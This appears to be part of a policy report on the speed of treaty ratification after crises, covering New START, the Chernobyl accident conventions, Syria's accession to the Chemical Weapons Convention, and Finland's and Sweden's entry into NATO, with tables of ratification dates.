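Four of the six treaties meet the twelve-month test, although only the Partial Test Ban followed an acute crisis. The ABM, INF and New START treaties each had only two parties, and their negotiators had already settled the technical details. So a crisis isn't necessary for fast ratification between two governments that both want a treaty. The Partial Test Ban was still about twice as fast as the next fastest, but it also required less of its parties, who didn't have to destroy weapons or admit inspectors.

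Most of the time between signing and ratification was spent waiting for the US Senate's consent. The Senate approved the Partial Test Ban Treaty 50 days after it was signed, the ABM Treaty after 69 days, the INF Treaty after 171 and New START after 258.

START I took more than three years to enter into force because the Soviet Union broke up five months after signing it, leaving long-range nuclear weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. In May 1992 all four agreed to take on the Soviet Union's obligations, and the three smaller states promised to give up nuclear weapons. The US Senate consented to ratification that October, but Russia would not bring the treaty into force until the other three had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Ukraine was the last to join, on 5 December 1994. The Soviet collapse made controlling these weapons more urgent, but it also raised the number of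 states whose agreement was needed from two to five.

### SALT II and the invasion of Afghanistan

President Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved it by only 9 votes to 6 in November, so it was already doubtful that two-thirds of the Senate would support it. In late December, Soviet forces invaded Afghanistan. On 3 January 1980, Carter asked the Senate to postpone considering the treaty, and the Senate never voted on it.

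If the Senate had acted on SALT II as quickly as it did on the test ban in 1963, it would have voted in early August 1979, almost five months before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Senators might have rejected the treaty even then, but the long wait exposed it to events unrelated to its terms. Both governments said they would respect the limits anyway as long as the other did, and they largely did until President Reagan abandoned the commitment in 1986.

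Earlier crises had set back the test-ban talks. In the spring of 1960, negotiators agreed on the outline of a ban that would exempt small underground tests, and left the number of inspections to be settled at a summit in Paris. On 1 May, the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, which ended the chance of a deal at the summit. Testing resumed in September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. A crisis seems to help when both sides see the danger as shared, as they did after the Cuban missile crisis, but it can stop a nearly finished agreement when each side blames the other.

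### The New START extension of 2021

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. It was due to expire on 5 February 2021, but the two governments could extend it by up to five years. Russia had long supported a full extension. The Trump administration wanted to include China and then attached conditions that Russia rejected, so the two governments had not agreed to an extension when Joe Biden became president on 20 January 2021.

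According to Reif and Bugos's *U.S., Russia Extend New START for Five Years* (2021), Biden and Putin spoke on 26 January, and the Kremlin sent parliament a bill to extend New START the same day. Russian officials had warned that approval might take weeks or months, but both chambers approved the bill on 27 January (RFE/RL, *Putin Signs Bill Extending New START Nuclear Arms-Control Treaty*). The lower house voted 399 to 0 (The Moscow Times, *Putin Hails Extension of New START Treaty*, 2021). Putin signed the law on 29 January, and the governments exchanged the final documents on 3 February, two days before the deadline.

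The United States could extend New START without a new legislative vote because the Senate had consented in 2010 to a treaty that already allowed an extension. This probably saved the treaty. Republicans held half the Senate's seats, and most of those in Congress who commented criticised the five-year extension, so Biden would have struggled to find 67 votes in two weeks or at all. The two governments took eight days from the leaders' call to the exchange of documents, but both were willing and were using an option they had already ratified, so this is little guide to how fast they could approve a new treaty.

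### After New START expired

Russia suspended its participation in New START in early 2023 and demanded that the United States end its support for Ukraine, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Both sides stopped exchanging data but said they still observed the numerical limits. In September 2025, with the extension due to expire the following February, Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year. President Trump called this a good idea. But Putin's foreign policy aide said the United States never formally replied, according to WHEE's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*.

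New START expired on 5 February 2026. The United States and Russia had known the date for five years, but they had used up the extension the treaty allowed and disagreed about what should replace it. Trump wanted a new treaty that included China. China refused because its arsenal is much smaller, and Russia wanted future talks to include British and French weapons. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discusses a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months. Arms Control Today's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* reports that Russia's presidential spokesman confirmed last-minute discussions, but American officials did not.

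No replacement had followed by mid-November 2026. In October, the Kremlin called for urgent talks but expected them to be long and complicated, VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* reported. Ahead of a planned summit in Shenzhen, Russia, China and the United States were also discussing a commitment to restrict the use of AI in nuclear arsenals, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026).

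## The nuclear accident conventions after Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, an explosion destroyed a reactor at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government made no public announcement until 28 April, after monitors in Sweden had detected the fallout. A treaty requiring states to warn each other of such radioactive releases entered into force six months and a day after the accident, and a second treaty, on emergency help, followed in February 1987.

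The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident took effect 31 days after states began signing it, less than half the time the Partial Test Ban Treaty took. But it at first bound only Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway, whereas the test ban bound all three of its pivotal states from the day it took effect. The United States took almost two years to ratify the notification convention.

### From the accident to an agreed text

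Government experts drafted both treaties in about four weeks in July and August 1986 at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, the organisation through which governments cooperate on civil nuclear energy. The IAEA's member states adopted them at a special session of its General Conference on 24–26 September, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). Signing opened on the last day of the session, exactly five months after the accident, and about fifty states signed immediately.

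The experts could build on non-binding guidelines that the IAEA had published on emergency assistance in 1984, and on reporting accidents and exchanging information across borders in 1985. The guidelines had not led the Soviet Union to warn its neighbours promptly in April 1986, but governments had already worked out much of what a warning should contain and how one country could send help to another.

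The two conventions didn't need a new organisation, unlike the euro rescue treaty. Under the United Nations' *Convention on early notification of a nuclear accident* (1986), the IAEA passes on warnings and keeps a list of national contact points, and its Director General is the depositary.

### What the conventions require

A state that has an accident must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and the countries that the accident may affect. It must then supply any available information that helps them limit the harm, such as the size and composition of the release and the weather forecast. The duty applies only if radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border and could be a safety concern for another state. In practice, the state with the accident first judges whether it does.

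The notification convention sets no standards for building or running a reactor and provides for no inspections. A party can leave on one year's notice. Parties can also refuse compulsory arbitration of disputes, as the Soviet Union, the United States, China and France did.

The other treaty, the Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency, is similarly undemanding. A state asked for help must promptly decide whether it can provide any and on what terms, but it may decline. The United States declared that it would expect repayment of its costs unless it said otherwise.

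The notification convention's list of facilities does not include nuclear weapons, but the five recognised nuclear-weapon states promised to report weapons accidents voluntarily. India considered the omission a serious defect, according to the declarations in Overheid.nl's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, but ratified in January 1988 because of those promises. Italy and Saudi Arabia wanted the convention to cover every accident, including those with purely domestic effects. Leaving out weapons probably helped governments agree quickly in 1986, as leaving out underground tests had in 1963.

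### How the notification convention took effect in a month

Under Article 12, the notification convention would enter into force thirty days after any three states, with or without nuclear power stations, had consented to be bound.

Article 12 also allowed a state to be bound by signature alone if it did not make its signature subject to ratification, so a government whose own law permitted this did not have to deposit a ratification document later. Denmark, Norway and Czechoslovakia, the only one of the three with nuclear power stations, all signed this way on 26 September, so they met the three-state requirement on the day the convention opened.

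Only Norway accepted the Assistance Convention by signature that day. The Soviet Union ratified it on 23 December, and the Ukrainian and Byelorussian republics followed on 26 January 1987, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1993), which lists the dates for both treaties. The two republics belonged to the Soviet Union but had their own seats at the United Nations and could join treaties separately. The convention entered into force on 26 February 1987 with these four as its first parties. Any three states were enough to bring it into force, so one government and the republics it controlled could provide nearly all the consents required.

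Both conventions also allowed a state to declare, when it signed or later, that it would apply them provisionally. By 29 September 1986, eleven states had done so, including the Soviet Union, China, West Germany and the United Kingdom, according to the declarations in the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1997). China referred to "the urgency of the question of nuclear safety". The United States and France made no such declaration.

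Some of these declarations were qualified. The United Kingdom promised to apply the conventions only as far as its existing laws and administrative arrangements allowed. This probably made little difference to notification, because a government can usually issue a warning without new legislation. The Netherlands excluded the paragraph of the Assistance Convention that protects foreign helpers against claims for damage. It applied the rest provisionally from 27 October 1986 until the treaty bound it on 24 October 1991, according to Overheid.nl's *Convention on assistance in the case of a nuclear accident*.

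### When the nuclear powers were bound

The table gives the dates for the notification convention. Each of the seven states ratified the Assistance Convention on the same day that it ratified the notification convention. The table counts days from 26 September 1986 for every state, although Japan signed only in March 1987.

| State | Ratified | Days from opening for signature | Bound from | Declared provisional application |
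|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 23 December 1986 | 88 | 24 January 1987 | Yes |
| United States | 19 September 1988 | 724 | 20 October 1988 | No |
| Japan | 9 June 1987 | 256 | 10 July 1987 | No |
| China | 10 September 1987 | 349 | 11 October 1987 | Yes |
| France | 6 March 1989 | 892 | 6 April 1989 | No |
| West Germany | 14 September 1989 | 1,084 | 15 October 1989 | Yes |
| United Kingdom | 9 February 1990 | 1,232 | 12 March 1990 | Yes |

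Any three states could bring the convention into force, so no state was pivotal for that step. But the convention could achieve its purpose only if the seven states with large nuclear industries joined. It entered into force 31 days after signature, while ratification by all seven of these arguably pivotal states took more than three years. Of the seven, only the Soviet Union, Japan and China ratified within twelve months.

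Provisional application narrowed this gap considerably. The Soviet Union, China, West Germany and the United Kingdom all accepted at least a qualified duty to give warning from the day they signed. The United States and France had no such duty until the treaty bound them in 1988 and 1989.

The gap also did less harm than it would have in an arms treaty. A Soviet warning would have been useful to Sweden whether or not the United States had joined, and the convention requires a party to warn any state that may be affected, even a non-party. The Partial Test Ban, by contrast, would have been of little use if three small states had brought it into force on their own.

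Once the notification convention was in force, governments had little reason to hurry, because their delay no longer kept it from taking effect for other states. Fewer than a quarter of the states that signed on the first day had consented to be bound a year later. Belgium, which had several reactors, ratified in 1999.

### Why some states took longer over assistance

Several governments handled the two conventions at very different speeds, although both followed the same accident and opened for signature on the same day. Finland ratified the Notification Convention after 76 days but the Assistance Convention only in November 1990. Sweden ratified the first after five months and the second in June 1992. Denmark accepted the Notification Convention immediately but had still not ratified the Assistance Convention at the end of 1996. Denmark's declarations in Overheid.nl's *Verdrag inzake de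 verlening van bijstand* are dated 26 September 2008.

The most likely reason is that the Assistance Convention affected more national law. A country that receives help must give foreign personnel immunity from legal proceedings, exempt them from certain taxes, and take responsibility for claims arising from their work. States could opt out of these provisions, and many did, but they first had to decide which ones conflicted with their laws. Japan, for example, excluded three kinds of tax from the exemption, and Sweden refused to extend the immunities to its own citizens and residents.

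Urgency may also have played a part, since the lack of a warning had angered other governments in April. Even so, the Nordic dates suggest that a crisis speeds up a treaty more when governments can carry it out under existing law than when they have to change the law.

### The Convention on Nuclear Safety

Governments did not agree on a treaty about the safety of nuclear power plants themselves until 1994. The Convention on Nuclear Safety requires its parties to regulate their civil nuclear power plants and submit reports for other parties to review. It opened for signature on 20 September 1994, more than eight years after Chernobyl. By the following April, 57 states had signed it and three had ratified it.

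The Convention on Nuclear Safety also had a much stricter entry-into-force clause. Article 31 of the text circulated by the IAEA required 22 ratifications, including 17 by states with a nuclear installation that had already operated, followed by a ninety-day wait. The treaty took effect on 24 October 1996, 765 days after signing began, according to the dates in Overheid.nl's *Convention on Nuclear Safety*, but by then it bound at least 17 states with nuclear installations.

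With the same clause and the same ratification dates, the notification convention would have entered into force around the end of 1989 instead of in October 1986. The delay might have been shorter, because governments might have ratified sooner if the treaty had depended on them. The three-state rule brought the convention into force up to three years earlier, but for most states with reactors it changed only when they could join a treaty already in force.

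### Whether Chernobyl ended a Cold War deadlock

Chatham House, a policy institute in London, claimed in a 2026 paper that Chernobyl forced cooperation on nuclear safety through binding conventions that Cold War tensions had previously blocked. The dates support the claim that the accident led to the conventions. Governments had agreed only on voluntary guidelines before the accident, but five months later they had two binding conventions. The Soviet Union ratified both before any other major nuclear power did.

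There is less evidence that Cold War tensions had been the obstacle. The chapter making this claim gives no example of an earlier draft that failed because of East–West rivalry. The IAEA published its guidelines in 1984 and 1985, when relations between the superpowers were still poor, so technical cooperation had continued. Neutral countries were also slow to ratify, with Austria taking until 1988 and Ireland until 1991. India made the sharpest objection in the declarations, which was to the privileges of the nuclear-weapon states, and these included governments on both sides of the Cold War. Distrust may still have discouraged governments from proposing a binding treaty earlier, but that would be hard to detect in the treaty records.

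A better explanation in the same chapter is that the IAEA provided a place to negotiate. The forum, the guidelines and the depositary were all in place before the 1986 accident. The chapter argues that crises speed up existing mechanisms but rarely create them, so governments should prepare institutions before an AI crisis.

Both conventions that governments agreed that year deal with what states do after an accident, so "nuclear safety" is also too broad a description of them. A treaty on preventing accidents came only after the Soviet Union dissolved. Cold War tensions may have blocked one even after Chernobyl, but reluctance to accept international rules for a domestic industry could explain the delay equally well.

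## Syria joins the Chemical Weapons Convention, 2013

On 21 August 2013, during Syria's civil war, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin struck Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. Twenty-four days later, under threat of American air strikes, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons and requires its parties to destroy any they have. The convention had been in force since 1997, so governments didn't have to draft a new treaty, as they had after Chernobyl. Syria gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals within a year of the attack, but it hid part of its programme and used chemical weapons again.

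### From the attack to accession

A UN team confirmed that the attack had killed hundreds of civilians, according to UN News' *UN Security Council agrees to rid Syria of chemical weapons* (2013). Flatoff's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026) estimates that 1,400 people died. The United States blamed the government of President Bashar al-Assad, which denied responsibility, and President Obama threatened air strikes.

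In early September, US Secretary of State John Kerry suggested that Assad could avoid the strikes by handing over all his chemical weapons. He added that Assad "isn't about to do it, and it can't be done, obviously", according to a press report reposted by Derechos. Russia, Assad's main foreign backer, took up the idea. On 12 September, Syria told the UN Secretary-General that it intended to apply the convention provisionally, and two days later it deposited its accession document.

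Also on 14 September, after three days of talks in Geneva, Kerry and the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, agreed on a plan for Syria's disarmament. In the *Framework for Elimination of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013), Russia and the United States expected Syria to list its weapons and sites within a week and aimed to eliminate the whole arsenal in the first half of 2014. Lavrov said he had not spoken to Syrian officials during the negotiations, so Syria seems to have had little direct part in setting the terms.

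Syria submitted its first list on 19 September. On 27 September, the Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the convention, adopted a detailed schedule. The same day, the UN Security Council unanimously ordered Syria to follow it. The convention entered into force for Syria on 14 October, 54 days after the attack.

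### What provisional application added

A state becomes a party to the convention thirty days after it accedes. Syria applied the convention provisionally during that period. In OPCW's *Destruction of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013), the Executive Council emphasised that this gave the convention "immediate effect" for Syria. The Council required inspections to begin by 1 October, almost two weeks before Syria became a party.

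Syria might have admitted inspectors that early even without provisional application. It had invited an OPCW team, and from 27 September the Security Council's resolution separately obliged it to cooperate. But the OPCW would have had weaker grounds for giving orders to a government outside its treaty. Its record of the September meeting, OPCW (2013), still describes Syria as "a State not Party" and treats its attendance as an exception. Provisional application gave the OPCW its own legal basis for starting work while the threat of strikes was recent.

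### A faster schedule than the convention's own

The table compares the convention's usual rules with what the United States, Russia and the OPCW required of Syria.

| Step | Convention's own rule | Schedule for Syria |
|---|---|---|
| First list of weapons and sites | None before the formal declaration | 21 September 2013, with further details by 4 October |
| Formal declaration | Thirty days after entry into force, or 13 November 2013 | 27 October 2013 |
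| Start of inspections | After the declaration | 1 October 2013 |
| Destruction of production and filling equipment | As soon as possible | 1 November 2013 |
| Elimination of all weapons material | As soon as possible | First half of 2014 |

The OPCW could set these dates without amending the convention. The original parties had until 2007 to destroy their weapons, but a state that joins later must destroy its weapons as soon as possible, and the Executive Council decides the order of destruction and how inspectors will verify it. The United States and Russia therefore only had to persuade the Council to adopt their timetable.

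According to The Trench's *Draft decision of the OPCW Executive Council on Syrian CW destruction*, the OPCW thought it could meet the mid-2014 deadline but would need extra capacity. The Council allowed it to rehire former inspectors on short contracts and asked the convention's parties for voluntary contributions. The OPCW already had an inspectorate, which saved the time needed to create one, but it was too small to disarm a country at war without help.

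### Why Syria joined so quickly

By 2013, the convention and its inspectorate had existed for sixteen years. Assad faced no independent parliament and could approve the accession by decree, whereas Kennedy had needed a Senate campaign for the test ban. These conditions explain how Syria could join within days of deciding to, but not why it decided in September 2013, since they had been in place for years while Syria stayed out.

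Syria most likely joined when it did because of the threat of force. AP (2026) reports that it joined to ward off air strikes. The Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian Joint Framework for Elimination of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013) similarly argued at the time that the weapons had become a liability to Assad, who could escape strikes only by giving them up under verification. The threat was credible, but strikes were not certain, since Obama had asked Congress to authorise them and Congress had not voted.

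Horror at the attack does not seem to have been enough on its own to make states join. The Executive Council urged every remaining non-party to join "as a matter of urgency and without preconditions". Israel and Egypt, two non-parties near Syria, faced no threat of strikes and did not join in the years that followed.

Russia's support also mattered because it offered Assad a way to avoid the strikes by accepting an ally's plan, and because it removed the risk of a Russian veto in the Security Council. The Arms Control Association noted that Russian backing for such a plan had been hard to imagine even a week earlier.

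But Russia also made the agreement harder to enforce. The two powers agreed in the framework that the Security Council should respond to violations with measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers sanctions and the use of force. The resolution included a similar commitment, according to extracts published by Rappler. However, Lavrov told the Council that it had not adopted the resolution under Chapter VII and that the text did not allow coercive measures, according to the UN summary of the meeting. Any punishment would therefore need another vote, which Russia could veto. The American threat had pushed Syria into the convention, but the agreement included no similar threat to make it comply. In February 2017, Russia and China vetoed proposed sanctions over chemical attacks in Syria.

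### The declared stockpile and later attacks

The last of the declared chemicals left Syria on 23 June 2014, about ten months after the Ghouta attack and in the middle of a civil war. In November 2013, the OPCW had set deadlines of 31 December for removing the most dangerous chemicals and 5 February 2014 for the rest. Syria missed both, as well as a revised target in late April, and destroying the chemicals abroad took longer still. The OPCW has since verified that all of these chemicals and all 27 declared production facilities were destroyed.

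Inspectors could not confirm that Syria had declared everything. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) lists 26 outstanding issues reported since 2014, only seven of which had been resolved by May 2026. The other 19 involve potentially large quantities of chemical agents and munitions.

Attacks also continued. Flatoff writes that the government used sarin against civilians in Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and that chlorine was used in Douma in April 2018. The United States responded to each with air strikes. By January 2026, OPCW investigators had identified the perpetrators in seven cases of chemical weapons use in Syria, according to Defence24's *Assad’s chemical legacy* (2026).

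The OPCW's 2013 decision required its Executive Council to meet within 24 hours if the Director-General reported a delay or a lack of cooperation, but this did not give the Council any means of compelling Syria to comply. In July 2020, the Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the facilities behind three attacks in March 2017. Syria did neither, and in April 2021, more than seven years after Syria joined, the convention's parties suspended some of its rights, including its vote.

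### What inspectors have found since Assad fell

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government under Ahmad al-Sharaa promised to help the OPCW find what remained of the chemical weapons programme. Assad's government had declared 26 locations. The OPCW now has information suggesting that more than 100 others may have been involved. By May 2026, its teams had visited more than 20 of these and judged that Syria might have to declare at least four. Laboratory tests had found chemical warfare agents in deteriorated barrels buried at one site.

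The largest discovery came that month, when inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, said there were more than 70, and that inspectors also found ingredients for sarin, according to The National (2026). UN Geneva (2026) reported that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta.

*How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* (Abdulghany, 2026) claims that the OPCW has confirmed that the 2013 declaration was a deliberate fraud. In its own report, the OPCW says only that the declaration "still cannot be considered as accurate and complete". The discovery shows that Assad's government had weapons it was obliged to declare. It does not by itself establish how many of them the government hid in 2013 and how many it made or acquired later, although either would have violated the convention.

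In June 2026, the new government amended the declaration, adding a production facility, two storage facilities, empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents. The OPCW restored Syria's rights in July. In August, inspectors verified that 42 aerial bombs had been destroyed, the first verified destruction of Syrian chemical munitions since 2014, according to a briefing in the UN's *The situation in the Middle East* (2026). The bombs were unfilled, according to Defence24.

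The search was still producing results in November 2026. Syria's state news agency, SANA, reported that OPCW Director-General Sabrina Dallafior said a team had identified what was probably equipment for producing or using chemical weapons.

A complete account of Syria's chemical weapons program may no longer be possible. Assad's government hid or destroyed records, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. Israel has bombed suspected chemical weapons sites, and 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a location near Aleppo after Syria reported them to the OPCW. Katoub told Arms Control Today that he did not expect Syria ever to produce a completely accurate declaration.

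### Whether haste or unwillingness weakened compliance

Syria's accession easily meets the twelve-month test, whether measured from the attack or from the decision to join. But it required less international coordination than the other cases. The convention already bound almost every other country, so only Syria had to consent, and it could not renegotiate the terms. Most of the diplomacy concerned the timetable, which took another thirteen days after Syria acceded. A government can join this quickly only if a suitable treaty already exists, so Syria's accession is weak evidence of how long several rival states would need to agree on a new one.

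Assad's unwillingness to disarm fully seems a better explanation than haste for the lasting gaps in Syria's declaration. Syria submitted its first list five days after acceding, in the middle of a war, so haste could explain some of the original gaps. But inspectors repeatedly asked Syria to resolve them, and they were still there when Assad fell more than eleven years later. The new government amended the declaration within about eighteen months of taking power, under the same convention and with the same inspectorate. It had good reasons to cooperate because it wanted Syria's rights restored and had no interest in protecting Assad's secrets.

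Coercion worked best on the weapons Assad had declared, because inspectors knew what to look for and could see whether he handed them over. It worked much less well on any he kept secret, though a slower process would probably not have solved that problem either. Without the threat of strikes, Assad might never have joined the convention, leaving the 1,300 tonnes of chemicals in Syria during a war that lasted another eleven years.

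## Finland and Sweden join NATO, 2022–2024

Finland and Sweden applied together to join NATO in May 2022, in response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine three months earlier. The thirty existing members signed the agreements to admit them on 5 July, and all but Hungary and Turkey had approved both by the end of September. Finland became a member on 4 April 2023, 273 days after the signing, and Sweden on 7 March 2024, after 611 days. Only Finland's entry therefore meets the twelve-month test.

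### Why every ally has to approve a new member

A state can join NATO only if all existing members agree to invite it, whereas Syria could join the Chemical Weapons Convention by its own decision. Garcia (2010), in *NATO Enlargement*, traces the unanimity rule to Article 10 of the North Atlantic Treaty, the alliance's 1949 founding agreement. The rule is strict because an attack on one ally counts as an attack on all, so each new member is another country that the others promise to defend.

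The allies consent to each new member by signing and ratifying a separate protocol, a short treaty. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Protocols to the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949* (2022), a protocol enters into force once every ally has notified the US government, the depositary, of its acceptance. NATO's Secretary General then invites the applicant to join, and it becomes a member when it deposits its own accession document.

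Under the treaty, each ally follows its own constitution when approving a new member. In 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson told American senators that each new member would create "in effect a new treaty", and that the president would therefore ask for the Senate's consent every time. Garcia found that presidents had kept this promise at every enlargement.

The accession protocols are routine. Finland's, printed in Tractatenblad's *Noord-Atlantisch Verdrag* (2022), opens with the same words as Montenegro's, printed in the Norwegian government's *Protocol to the North Atlantic Treaty on the Accession of Montenegro*, except for the country's name. Parliaments vote only on whether to admit the country, since there are no terms to renegotiate.

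### What the invasion changed

Finland and Sweden had stayed out of military alliances for decades. Public support for joining NATO rose steeply in both countries after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NATO Enlargement to Sweden and Finland* (2024), and reached 76 per cent in Finland by May 2022.

Neither country needed much preparation to join. Both had worked with NATO since 1994 and sent troops on its operations, and Finland already spent more than the 2 per cent of national output that NATO asks of its members. Alexander Stubb, a former Finnish prime minister, wrote in a comment quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, "Applicants do not get more NATO compatible than this." When the war led both governments to seek membership, their decades of cooperation with NATO allowed the allies to accept them almost immediately.

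### The first 28 allies

Canada and Denmark ratified Finland's accession protocol on the day it was signed, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Accession of the Republic of Finland*. Iceland, Norway and the United Kingdom followed within three days, and the median time for all allies was 40 days.

The figure of 28 allies by late September counts domestic approvals. Only 24 had deposited their ratifications by the end of that month, and Greece, the 28th, did so on 14 October. Croatia's parliament approved Finland's protocol on 15 July, according to Narodne novine's *Zakon o potvrđivanju Protokola uz Sjevernoatlantski ugovor o pristupanju Republike Finske* (2022), but Croatia did not ratify until 25 August.

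In the United States, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee held its hearing on 22 June 2022, before anyone had signed the protocols. President Biden submitted them on 11 July. The committee approved them eight days later, after defeating an amendment from Senator Rand Paul by 15 votes to 3, and the full Senate consented on 3 August by 95 votes to 1. Unlike Kennedy with the test ban, Biden did not have to win over reluctant military leaders.

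Ratifying early had no legal effect, because the protocols could not enter into force until every ally had ratified them. In the euro crisis, Greece and Portugal had waited weeks after domestic approval before completing ratification, for a similar reason. Most NATO governments did not wait in 2022, probably because they wanted to show support for the applicants and press any ally that hesitated.

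### What Turkey and Hungary asked for

Turkey began bargaining before the signing. At NATO's Madrid summit in June 2022, it dropped its objection to inviting the two countries in return for a joint memorandum. Finland and Sweden confirmed that they considered the PKK, a Kurdish militant group, a terrorist organisation, and promised to prevent its activities and address Turkey's requests to extradite suspects (Euronews, 2022).

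The Los Angeles Times' *NATO nations sign accession protocols for Sweden and Finland* (2022) reported that, despite this agreement, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan warned that Turkey's parliament could still refuse to ratify. Journalists were already asking whether the memorandum required Sweden and Finland to hand over a specific list of people, which both countries' foreign ministers denied.

In March 2023, Erdoğan announced that he was satisfied with Finland but not with Sweden. Turkey's parliament approved Finland's membership on 30 March, a few days after Hungary's, according to Reuters' *Turkish parliament ratifies Finland's NATO accession as Sweden kept waiting* (2023). Finland's own parliament had already approved membership on 1 March, according to the Finnish government notice *Government issued a decree on the North Atlantic Treaty* (2023), so Finland was ready to join as soon as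 Turkey and Hungary finished. Turkey completed its ratification on 4 April, and Finland joined the same day.

Sweden passed a new anti-terrorism law, and in July 2023 Erdoğan agreed to move forward with ratifying Sweden's membership. He then publicly linked the parliamentary vote to Turkey's purchase of F-16 fighter jets from the United States. American officials insisted the two matters were separate, but the Biden administration formally notified Congress of the sale only after Turkey ratified in January 2024.

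Hungary's demands were harder to identify. The Congressional Research Service describes them as mostly grievances about Swedish and EU criticism of the rule of law in Hungary. According to Hit 96.7, Hungary's parliament approved Sweden's membership on 26 February 2024, shortly after the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, visited and the two countries signed an arms deal. Hungary was to buy four Swedish Gripen fighters. The deal was less of a concession than Sweden's new law because Hungary was paying for the aircraft. The Congressional Research Service says only that the deal may have helped.

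Turkey's demands may not explain all of the delay. After Turkey approved Finland's membership but not Sweden's, Swedish Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson said that Turkish domestic politics played a significant part and that Sweden was waiting for Turkey's elections in May, the Las Vegas Sun reported.

### Why urgency helps a holdout

Under a unanimity rule, the more a delay harms the other members, the more they should be willing to concede to a holdout to end it. If each month of delay harms them five times as much in a crisis as in calm times, the most a government could demand for ending a holdout of the same length is also five times as large, even though its vote is no different. The concessions it actually wins also depend on how much the delay harms the holdout itself. Turkey and Hungary already had NATO's protection, so waiting harmed them relatively little.

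Haller and Holden, cited in *An opportunity cost theory of US treaty behavior*, argue that domestic ratification involves a similar trade-off, in which a supermajority requirement strengthens a country's negotiating position but makes the treaty more likely to fail.

One way the other allies could reduce the concessions a holdout demanded was to penalize delay. In February 2023, 29 US senators wrote that they would not consider supporting the sale of F-16s to Turkey until it had ratified both protocols. Because the sale was a reward for approval and blocking it was a penalty for delay, it is hard to say how much Turkey gained by waiting.

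Finland and Sweden had planned to join together, but each had its own protocol, so Finland could go ahead when Turkey objected only to Sweden. Greece and Turkey had joined in 1952 under a single protocol. If the allies had used a single protocol in 2022, Finland would have waited another 338 days. Having separate protocols meant that Sweden also needed approval from Finland as a new ally, but Finland ratified Sweden's protocol on the day it joined.

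The allies could also make the wait less dangerous for the applicants by promising to help them even before they joined. The euro rescue treaty's 90 per cent rule allowed states to proceed without holdouts, but the NATO allies could not do the same because no ally can be made to defend a new member against its will.

A single member can also win major concessions without a crisis. Greece blocked North Macedonia's attempts to join NATO until the country agreed to change its name, SeeNews reported. Greece then became the first ally to ratify North Macedonia's accession protocol, fifteen days after it was signed. Turkey might have made the same demands of Sweden in peacetime. The war gave Sweden and the other allies a stronger reason to meet those demands, but there is no direct way to measure how much more they conceded because of it.

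### Protection before membership

After the signing, Finland and Sweden could attend NATO meetings and see more of its intelligence, but the alliance's defence clause did not yet cover them, according to Thai PBS World's *Finland, Sweden sign to join NATO but need ratification*. Russia had warned in March 2022 of "serious military and political consequences" if they joined.

President Biden promised to help Finland and Sweden "deter and confront any aggression" while they waited to join. The Congressional Research Service (2022) reported that American officials had not said what this help would involve, and it suggested a larger US military presence and more joint exercises. The United States and NATO held more exercises with the two countries before they joined, partly to reassure them. NATO's Secretary General, Jens Stoltenberg, also assured them of the alliance's support.

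These assurances needed no parliamentary votes, so allies could give them immediately, but they were much weaker than membership. Unlike provisional application, Biden's promise left the United States free to decide what help to send, if any. The assurances probably made the delay easier to tolerate, which reduced the holdouts' leverage but also the pressure to finish ratification.

### Enlargements without a crisis

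The table compares Finland's protocol with four earlier ones. The dates come from the Dutch Treaty Database's *Accession of the Republic of Estonia*, *Accession of the Republic of Croatia*, *Protocol to the North Atlantic Treaty on the Accession of Montenegro* and *Accession of the Republic of North Macedonia*. Estonia was one of seven countries whose protocols the allies signed on the same day in 2003. The last three columns give the number of days from signature to ratification.

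| New member | Signed | Allies | Median ally | All but two allies | Last ally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 26 March 2003 | 19 | 251 | 336 | 338 |
| Croatia | 9 July 2008 | 26 | 226 | 247 | 264 |
| Montenegro | 19 May 2016 | 28 | 249 | 349 | 364 |
| North Macedonia | 6 February 2019 | 29 | 162 | 306 | 407 |
| Finland | 5 July 2022 | 30 | 40 | 101 | 273 |

Most allies ratified far faster in 2022 than in the earlier enlargements, with the median ally taking between a sixth and a quarter of the time. Of the 29 allies that ratified both North Macedonia's protocol and Finland's, all but Greece, Hungary and Slovenia ratified Finland's faster. Germany took 196 days to ratify North Macedonia's and 15 to ratify Finland's, while the United Kingdom took 260 and 3.

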